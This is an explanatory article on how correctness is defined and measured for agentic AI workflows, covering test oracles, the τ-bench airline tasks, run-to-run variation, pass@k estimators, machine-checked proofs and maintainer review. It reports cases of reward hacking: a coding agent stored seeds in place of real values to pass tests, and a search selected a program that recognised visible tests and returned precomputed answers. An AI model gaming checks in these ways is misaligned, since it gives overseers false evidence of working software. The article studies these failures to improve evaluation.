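# What "correctness" means for workflows that use agentic AI

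## What a software check assumes and what agentic AI changes

In software engineering, a program is correct if it does what its makers and users intend. Engineers mostly establish this with tests, in which they run the program on a chosen input, compare the output with the answer they expect, and record a pass or a fail. This method works well for a program that sorts a list or computes a tax bill, but less well for AI agents.

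An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as a database or a web search and reacting to what they return. A workflow is everything that turns a request into a delivered result, including the agent, its tools, the checks, the retries and the people who step in. A run is one complete attempt by the agent, and two runs on the same request can end differently. Researchers and engineers disagree about what it means for the result of such a workflow to be correct, starting with things that testers of ordinary programs could take for granted.

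### The parts of an ordinary test

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into an input, the program under test, the output, and the procedure for deciding whether the output is correct. Its example is a small function, isLeapYear. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The year 1900 is not divisible by 400, so a tester who enters it expects the answer "false". One run is enough to show whether the function passes this test.

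One run is enough only because three assumptions hold. First, somebody could write down the right answer before the program ran. Second, another run on 1900 would return the same value. Third, the expected value came from the rules of the calendar, not from the program. A tester who copied it from isLeapYear's output would approve that output even if it were wrong.

Software testers call a check that decides whether a program behaved correctly a "test oracle", a term William Howden introduced in 1978. Reliable checks are often hard to find, and were long before AI agents existed. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed the literature on this difficulty, which they define as the challenge of distinguishing a system's desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. For example, people write programs to simulate next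 week's weather because they don't already know it, so they have no known answer to check the output against when the program runs.

Their definitions remain useful for agents. A check D is a function that takes a record of what testers did to a system and what they observed, and returns true or false. Ground truth, G, is an imaginary check that is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D implies G), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G implies D). In general, no check is both. An unsound check accepts some wrong results, called false acceptances, while an incomplete one rejects some correct results.

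Testers have found partial ways round the problem, but each can miss a bug in isLeapYear. Suppose a programmer forgot the rule about centuries, so the function returns "true" for 1900. An assertion states a condition that the output must meet, such as that any year reported as a leap year divides by 4. The faulty function passes, since 1900 divides by 4. A metamorphic relation compares related runs, for instance by requiring the same answer twice for the same year. The function passes again because it gives the same wrong answer both times. Differential testing compares two programs that ought to agree, and would catch the bug unless the other programmer had also forgotten the rule. Barr and colleagues observe that where none of these methods is adequate, the last resort is a person's judgement. They also define a "probabilistic" oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a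 verdict, so the idea of a probabilistic check predates agents too.

### An agent at the airline desk

Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle customers' requests to change their flights. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test built around this job. A language model plays the customer. The agent under test has a policy document and tools for searching flights and for booking, changing and cancelling reservations in a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

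A customer with a basic economy ticket asks for a different flight. Under the airline's policy:

- nobody may change the flights on a basic economy ticket;
- any ticket, basic economy included, may move to another cabin if the customer pays the difference;
- a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight, and otherwise can cancel a basic economy ticket only with travel insurance that covers the reason;
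- before any update to the database, the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes".

The booking software does not enforce the rules on changes and cancellations, so the agent has to apply them. In Yao and colleagues' example, the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database with a single goal state that the designers specified beforehand, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The run passes only if the database matches and the messages contain those facts.

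This looks much like the test of isLeapYear because the designers phrased each simulated customer's instructions so that only one final database could be right. They ran trials and reworded the instructions until they saw no ambiguity left. Real customers are vaguer, and one who must be in Boston by Friday evening might be content with any of three flights.

The rules also permit upgrading the ticket to economy and then changing the flight, which their writers may not have intended. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy while working on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the user. An airline that loses fare revenue through the loophole might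 not count that solution as a success.

Even careful designers get the expected answer wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of agents attempting the 50 airline tasks. They started with tasks on which almost every agent failed and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine the goal state conflicted with the policy, in eight the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was at fault. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 agents completed in five runs out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so much of the agents' apparent unreliability came from an incomplete check.

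### From a point to a distribution

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued". The same query may produce different but equally acceptable responses, and what is acceptable can depend on context and on who is asking. For example, a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers.

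A little notation makes the phrase precise. Let A be the set of acceptable outcomes for a request, and P(y) the probability that a run ends in outcome y. The chance of an acceptable result is then

p = the sum of P(y) over all outcomes y in A.

For isLeapYear and the input 1900, A contains one value, and the program always returns the same value. So p is either 0 or 1, and one run is enough to tell which. For the flight agent, A may contain several outcomes, and the runs spread over many outcomes, some in A and some not, so p can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A single passing run is weak evidence about p, since an agent with p = 0.5 passes half the time.

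The notation also separates two difficulties that are easy to confuse. A request can have many right answers, and an agent can respond differently to the same request from run to run. Either can happen without the other, and better specifications help only with the first.

A has to cover more than the final answer. A run also produces a trajectory, the sequence of actions the agent took and the observations it received, and some failures appear only there. If the agent cancels the old ticket and books the right new flight without waiting for the customer's "yes", the final database matches the goal state, so the run passes even though the agent broke the rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary for success but not sufficient. Failed runs can also do harm. A tester can run isLeapYear a thousand times without harming anyone, but if the agent cancels the old ticket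 and then finds the new flight full, the customer has lost a seat that a retry may not recover. A bare pass or fail also hides how serious a failure is. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that makes a minor syntax error with one that deletes an entire branch of a code repository, and both score zero.

The check also becomes less independent. Many workflows let the agent revise its output in response to feedback, which is called refinement, and stop once a check passes. The check then helps produce the result as well as judge it, and the errors that survive tend to be the ones it cannot detect. Often the check is itself another language model, or a test that a language model wrote. Mughal and Bilal propose asking what supports the verdict: a written specification, a separately developed program, or only what the model absorbed in training. Just over half of the studies they reviewed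 reach a verdict without a specification. They also treat agreement among several programs by the same model as weaker support than agreement with an independently developed program. At the airline desk, a model that misreads the fare rules while serving the customer may misread them again while grading the conversation.

Finally, an agent usually reports on its own result. isLeapYear returns only "false", whereas an agent that books a flight ends with a message such as "Your flight has been booked", which can be wrong, as can the booking itself. Anthropic distinguishes that message from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

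### Why two runs differ

Most of the deliberate variation comes from the way language models produce text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across the tokens.

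*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. For simplicity, it treats each action as a single token. The first four columns of figures below come from the tutorial. The last column, added here, is the sum of the squares of the unrounded probabilities in each row.

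| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | Chance that two runs choose the same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

So at a temperature of 1, two runs of the same agent on the same request diverge at this step more often than not. The difference then grows, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, and each action changes what the agent observes afterwards. A flight agent that starts by searching for seats may never look at the fare class, while one that starts with the reservation sees "basic economy" immediately.

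Setting the temperature to zero, which in practice means always taking the token with the highest score, removes the random draw, but runs can still differ. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of addition can matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Companies that serve language models process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can determine the order in which the chip adds. The same request can therefore produce scores that differ in their last digits. If two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues the text from that token.

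In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued that this variation comes mainly from changing load on the server, which alters the batch size, and that it affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips (quoted in Willison, 2025). Engineers had previously blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a paper from November, gives the same numerical explanation as He and colleagues and treats the problem as current. An airline's agent could therefore handle the same request differently depending on how many other people were using the server.

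Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this randomness affects scores. They ran three models in two software frameworks and at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Across the ten runs, the score of an otherwise identical agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. One agent at that setting solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Average scores were between about 16% and 64%, whereas Anthropic puts leading models above 80% on the same benchmark. Scores near 100% have less room to vary, so the spread for the strongest agents may well be narrower.

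An agent's behaviour can still be repeated in principle. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce identical text, even with sampling, if the weights, the input, the numerical conditions and the stream of pseudo-random numbers all match. An airline can arrange this in a laboratory but not at the service desk, where seats sell out, databases change between requests, and the model's provider may install a new version overnight. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, add that changes to prompts, models or tool interfaces can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted, so an agent that passes a check may fail it after the next update.

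### Four views of a correct flight change

People who build, study and use such workflows have settled on different replacements for the single comparison. Applied to the customer at the airline desk, they come to this:

- The flight change is correct if it passes a fixed check, such as a match between the final database and a goal state; where several tries are allowable, researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
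- The flight change is correct if the people who rely on it accept it, among them the customer who has to travel and the airline that has to honour the ticket.
- The agent is correct only if it handles the same request properly every time, which researchers express as pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.
- A correct result includes knowing how likely it is to be right, so that about nine in ten of the bookings to which the agent attaches 90% confidence are in order, a property called calibration.

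These views can lead to different verdicts on the same booking. An agent that upgrades the ticket and then changes the flight fails a check whose goal state is an unchanged reservation, but the customer may still be delighted. If the agent finds that route in only six runs out of ten, the next customer with the same ticket and request may be told that no change is possible.

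## The view that a result is correct if it passes a fixed check

Some engineers test agents almost exactly as they would ordinary software. They set a check in advance, let the agent work until an output passes, and call that output correct. On this view, it doesn't matter how many earlier outputs failed or how bad they were.

The argument for this view is that the workflow delivers an output only if its check, D, accepts it, and if D is sound, everything it accepts is correct. The agent's success rate, p, then affects only the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds in one run out of a hundred needs 100 attempts on average, and one that succeeds in half its runs needs two, but the outputs delivered are correct in both cases. An incomplete check, which rejects some correct outputs, mostly just adds attempts. Mathematicians judge proofs in much the same way, regardless of how many failed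 drafts came before.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applied the argument to AI models that write proofs about programs. He wrote that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the agent has to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code.

A recent example involves FizzBuzz, a children's counting game in which players replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Programmers compete to print the sequence as fast as possible. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had AI agents write the program in assembly, a low-level language in which mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. A theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies that every byte the program prints on up to 64 threads is correct.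 Once the agents had a verified version, they kept reworking it for speed. The slowest run of the final program printed 334 gigabytes a second, faster than the best human-written program on the same machine.

### Generate, check, retry

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes how programmers set up this kind of loop. Suppose the agent has to repair the version of isLeapYear that lacks the century rule.

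1. A person, a schedule or an event starts the loop. Its designer has already fixed the check, say the right answers for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and a budget of five attempts.
2. The agent writes a new version of the function.
3. Software runs the check on it.
4. If the new version passes, the loop delivers it and stops.
5. If it fails, the loop either discards it and asks for a fresh sample, or returns the error to the agent for refinement.
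6. The loop goes back to step 2, unless it has used up the budget or recent attempts have brought no progress.

Macedo recommends a separate name for each way a loop can stop: success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. The argument from soundness depends on this rule, because a loop that returns its fifth attempt when the budget runs out is returning an output that failed the check.

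Macedo also classified fifty loops from a public catalogue by the main check each one used. Half used a deterministic check, such as a comparison with an expected output, and a fifth used a rule, such as a required format. A language model's judgement was the main check in 22%, and a person's in one loop. About three quarters of the loops named their end states. The catalogue is evidence of how people write such loops, but it doesn't measure how often the loops deliver correct work.

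### The chance that at least one attempt passes

If the attempts are independent fresh samples and each passes with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the loop succeeds within its budget is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Testers don't know p, so they run the agent n times and count c successes. The "plug-in" estimate replaces p with c/n, giving 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ. When k is 2 or more, this estimate is too low on average. The curve (1 − p)ᵏ is steeper at low p, so an unlucky batch of runs lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky batch raises it.

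A better estimate comes from counting groups of runs. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(n−c,k) of these groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is

1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k).

Any k of the runs are k independent attempts, so each group of k has probability (1 − p)ᵏ of containing only failures. The expected share of all-failure groups is therefore also (1 − p)ᵏ, which makes the estimator unbiased. It needs at least k runs. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) credit the estimator to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021.

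Take an agent that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10. There are C(10,5) = 252 groups of five runs, of which C(7,5) = 21 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. It treats the five attempts as draws with replacement, so the same failed run can count more than once. The gap is widest when successes are few:

| Successes in 10 runs | Unbiased estimate of pass@5 | Plug-in estimate |
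|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.969 |

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many experiments, but its estimate from a single experiment can be further from the truth than the plug-in formula's. If p is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832, and the plug-in formula gives exactly this value for the experiment with three successes. But another ten runs might produce one success or five. Averaged over all such experiments, the unbiased estimator gives 0.832 and the plug-in formula gives 0.760.

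A benchmark's average pass rate should not be used in the formula either. Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of a set of tasks and 0.8 on the rest, for an average of 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.884. Calculating pass@5 for each task and then averaging gives 0.754, because many of the retries go to easy tasks that the agent usually passes on the first try. Retries do not help at all on a task where p is 0.

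### Tests, database states and proofs

All of this counts results that pass a check, and passing is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the check is reliable. If the check can accept wrong results, each further attempt is another chance for it to accept one.

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. An agent could make isLeapYear pass by adding a line that returns false for 1900. That version gives the right answer for all four test years but the wrong one for 2100. A fuzz test generates far more inputs automatically, but nobody has worked out the right answers for them, so it usually checks only for crashes and similar failures. It would usually miss a wrong answer for 1900, which doesn't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should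 work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Comparing database states, as τ-bench does, checks what a run did. Any sequence of actions that ends in the goal state passes, and the comparison also catches side effects, such as cancelling another passenger's seat. But it covers only one request from one starting state, and someone has to write down the goal state first. For a real customer, the airline can usually check only general conditions, such as whether she has one seat on each flight and has paid any difference in fare. The comparison also happens only after the agent has acted.

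A machine-checked proof can cover every input. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The theorem for isLeapYear would be that, for every year y, the function returns "true" exactly when 4 divides y and either 100 does not divide y or 400 does. A small program called a kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules, even when the proof is millions of lines long and its author is unreliable.

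The kernel and the statement both still need care. Lean's kernel had a soundness bug that came to light in 2026. The statement can also be wrong. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which requires that aⁿ + bⁿ never equal cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since an agent can prove it and the kernel will accept the proof. Models often fail to write precise statements. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the best late-2025 model they tested wrote adequate ones for 28% of 164 small programming problems.

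Yang and colleagues also point out that a successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed attempt may mean only that the prover was too weak. The best model could prove, for only 50 of the 164 problems, that the expert-written specification accepted every correct test case. Today's models are much stronger, but a failed attempt still doesn't show that a program is wrong, and a loop that relies on proof will sometimes fail to verify a correct program.

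### The Riemann hypothesis and 123 software libraries

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that month that he had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

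The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. For two of these checkers there is also a formal guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that they reject every invalid proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not affect them.

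In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged checks on all 175,187 modules. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the simple cheat of adding the desired conclusion as an axiom and then "proving" it in one line. The checks did not depend on how Alpöge and Claude found the proof or how many attempts failed. This is about as close as any real case comes to the ideal of a sound check, partly because other people wrote the statement being proved.

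Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from October, applied proof to existing software. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests and turned what each test looks for into a theorem, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof system, checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property:

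for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

Fuzzing could never establish this. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different ten-byte inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 38 million years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs are about 180 million lines long, and Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way that fuzzing had missed.

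The guarantee has definite limits:

- It covers 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed in data, and not every function in the libraries.
- It does not extend to inputs of 64 MB or more.
- It applies to single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a processor design, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones have other processors.
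- Claude patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about patched code does not cover the copies that people installed earlier.
- A program can exit normally with the wrong answer. A decompression library that returned the wrong data for every file could still satisfy the theorem.

A proof can establish more when someone has already written down what the correct result is. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the published standard.

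### When an attempt has already issued a refund

Somebody can delete a failed proof and try again, but a failed attempt by the agent at the airline desk may have lasting effects. If the agent refunds $400 to a customer who isn't entitled to it and the check then rejects the run, the money has already left the airline's account before the next attempt begins. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks, because they restore the database before every run, and pass@k is calculated as if failed attempts had no lasting effects.

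Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, issues a wrong refund with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails harmlessly. Pass@5 is 0.832, as before. But the chance of reaching a success within five attempts without a wrong refund on the way is

0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴) = 0.692,

and the chance of at least one wrong refund is 0.231. With an unlimited budget, pass@k approaches 1, while the chance of a success without a wrong refund never rises above 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. So a larger budget makes the agent look better by this measure and also makes a wrong refund more likely.

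Defenders of the view can reply that a well-designed workflow would never let an unchecked attempt affect the airline's money. The agent should work where failures are harmless, and the workflow should act once, after the check has passed. Engineers have three main ways to arrange this, each better suited to some actions than to others.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent or its code can't damage anything outside. The Xena post describes a review, requested by Anthropic, of 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic's AI had generated. The reviewer put the code in a sandbox before compiling it because it could in theory delete all his files. Sandboxing almost completely answers the objection for programs and proofs. An airline could likewise let the agent try a flight change on a copy of its database. But the copy goes out of date, and somebody else may take the last seat before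 the agent books it, so the workflow has to check again when it acts.

Rollback returns a workflow to an earlier state after an error. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts later steps before the check on an earlier step has finished. If the check leads to a substantially different output, the system returns to the last verified output and redoes the steps that depended on it. Accuracy rose by 18.3% on average compared with no checking, and running ahead of the checks cut execution time by up to 48.7%. The checks were done by language models, so they were weaker than a proof or a database comparison. Running ahead is safe when the next step is more computation, because the system can discard the result. If the next step is a refund, the airline has to recover the money from the customer, who may already have spent it.

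With approval, a person must agree to a proposed action before the agent takes it. The airline's policy already requires the customer's "yes", which protects her from a change she didn't ask for. It protects the airline less, since a customer who wants a refund will approve one that the rules forbid. The airline could also have an employee approve refunds, but the decision would then depend on what the employee notices and considers acceptable, and Macedo classes human sign-off as supervision, not automated verification.

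## The view that a result is correct if the people who rely on it accept it

Other researchers and engineers define correctness by the judgement of the people who use a result or are accountable for it. On this view, a check is useful to the extent that it predicts their judgement, which determines whether an output is correct even when tests give the opposite result.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed this view for software that agents write. They distinguish five things that are easy to confuse in a test as simple as the one for isLeapYear. The last column of the table applies their terms to the airline desk.

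| Term | Meaning | At the airline desk |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (I) | What the responsible people want the software to do once it is in use | Customers get where they need to go, and the airline collects what they owe |
| Requirements (R) | The written, partial record of that intent | The policy document |
| Environment model (M) | The conditions that a test represents or assumes | A mock database and a simulated customer |
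| Real world (W) | The conditions that the software actually meets | Seats that sell out, customers who are vague or dishonest |
| Evaluator (E) | The procedure that accepts or rejects the software | A comparison of the final database with a goal state |

They call the software itself P. An agent revises P until the evaluator accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass.

This condition includes neither intent nor the real world. The agent has only approximations of both, and either can be wrong.

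### Three gaps, one of which a proof can close

The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Often the writers left something out, as when they ask for a way to "put and get values" without saying that a value should survive a crash. The wording may also be ambiguous, two requirements may conflict, or people may change their minds. The upgrade loophole in the airline's policy is a requirement gap if the airline never meant to allow it. An agent can widen the gap by inventing a rule, such as silently dropping duplicate refund requests.

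The model gap is the difference between test conditions and conditions in use. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.) Nobody else buys seats in τ-bench's mock database, so an agent that passes there may still fail when other customers are buying seats at the same time. Models also go out of date. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program for graphics chips that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory.

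The evaluation gap is a fault in the check itself, where E accepts P even though P breaks a written requirement in a situation that M includes. For example, E would accept a version of isLeapYear that is right for the four years in the test but wrong for 2100.

A sound machine-checked proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every situation in M. But it takes R and M as given, so it can't establish that R matches what people want or that M includes everything important. People's full intent isn't written down anywhere to compare with R, and anything M omits is also missing from the proof. A more detailed model has the same problem with whatever it still omits.

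Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour when they see it but cannot state the rule beforehand, and they learn what they want partly by using the product. For example, an airline's agent may pay out several thousand dollars before the airline realises that a person should approve large refunds.

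Proponents of this view allow exceptions where both the intent and the relevant world are tightly bounded. For example, if all anyone wants from an 8-bit adder, a small circuit, is that it output (x + y) mod 256 for each of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, the requirement is exact and a proof can settle whether the circuit meets it. That proof doesn't establish how fast the circuit runs or how hot it gets. Mathematics is similar because the relevant world is the formal system itself, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle far more than a proof about a booking system could.

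All of this is about whether the gaps can be ruled out with certainty. Even if they can't, they could still be small in most projects, and the only way to find out how large they are is to measure them.

### The store that kept no values

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which agents write such stores from scratch and revise them for speed. On one workload, the agents made no progress for about 12 rounds, then produced a version that had roughly six times the throughput and passed every correctness test.

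A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The benchmark computes each value from the key and a small seed instead of using real data, and the agent had identified this pattern. Its store kept a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever a test asked for it, so it could not return real data such as a customer's photograph. One of the example specifications has 8 GB of memory and 250 million values of 100 bytes each. The values would take up 25 GB, but the seeds take up 4 GB and fit in memory.

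Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure to both outer gaps, saying that nobody had written that the store must keep whatever clients send, and that the test values were predictable although real ones are not. The first point is debatable, because the specification did require a read to return the last value written, and doing that for every value a client might send already implies storing them. The most important repair was to the test. Liu and colleagues recommend test values that contain hidden randomness, along with checks that restart the store or put its memory under pressure.

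Other failures in the same project fit the framework better. One specification set a memory budget of 8 GB, and the first workable store used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. The author had assumed that any reasonable engineer would leave some room. Another store was fast because it used each key directly as a position in a table, which works only if the keys are closely packed whole numbers. Liu and colleagues treat this as cheating if the customer's keys could be anything, but as a legitimate optimisation if the customer has said that the keys will always be such numbers. Whether the code is correct therefore depends on what the customer wants from it.

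The reviewer looked at the code only because the gain was so surprising. A 10% improvement from the same trick might well have gone unnoticed. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second agent that inspects the code every few rounds for such tricks and writes new tests to exclude them. With this agent, the workflow produced stores that passed all the tests and beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by a factor of up to 4.6.

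Engineers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Krentsel and colleagues define it as a false acceptance in which a requirement gap or a model gap lets behaviour that violates people's intent raise a program's score, and the loop selects the program for that reason. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend harm.

### Asking the maintainers

A study from March 2026 measured how often the results of a widely used check differ from the judgment of the people who rely on the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems that users reported in open-source projects. An agent receives the report and the code and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The patch passes if the changed code passes tests that the agent hasn't seen. In the real projects, the programmers who look after the code, called maintainers, decide which changes to merge into it.

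The researchers recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models as they would any other contribution, without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. The researchers divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%.

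After the adjustment for strictness, the test-based scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers', with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, so they were wrong by almost any definition. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to maintainers because they have to read and extend the code for years. These patches are correct when judged by a fixed check but incorrect when judged by acceptance.

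This is the best direct evidence that passing tests and being acceptable can come apart, but it has several weaknesses:

- The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The researchers themselves do not take the result as a limit on what agents can do.
- The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and today's agents may do much better.
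- The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches.
- The tasks covered 19% of one benchmark, all of them programming.

The maintainers' acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When the researchers kept only models that had been the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The data are compatible with a gap that is growing, stable or shrinking.

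### Visible and held-out tests

Such studies take up maintainers' time, which limits them to a few hundred patches. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human judge with a second set of tests that the agent never sees. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering a single feature. The held-out tests combine features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both in the same query and then filters the groups. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference version passes every test.

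The measure is a simple difference:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, so the held-out scores distinguished them much better than the visible scores did. On tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines in the reference version, the largest gap between visible and held-out scores (Δ) was 21 percentage points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no held-out tests. At the 90th percentile, where only a tenth of runs had a larger gap, Δ grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size.

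The data only loosely fit that figure. The R² was 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some small tasks have features that interact awkwardly, and some large ones divide neatly into separate parts. A manager could not use line count to predict how much a particular test report overstates the quality of the work.

Zhao and colleagues recorded Δ at every step of longer searches. It stayed above zero throughout, and the worst cases often got worse. Defenders of fixed checks might have expected further work to remove it, since a finished program handles combinations that an unfinished one fails. A search for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, shows how Δ can grow. At one point the search had produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it found a 2,900-line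 program that recognised each visible test and returned a precomputed answer. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected it because it kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests.

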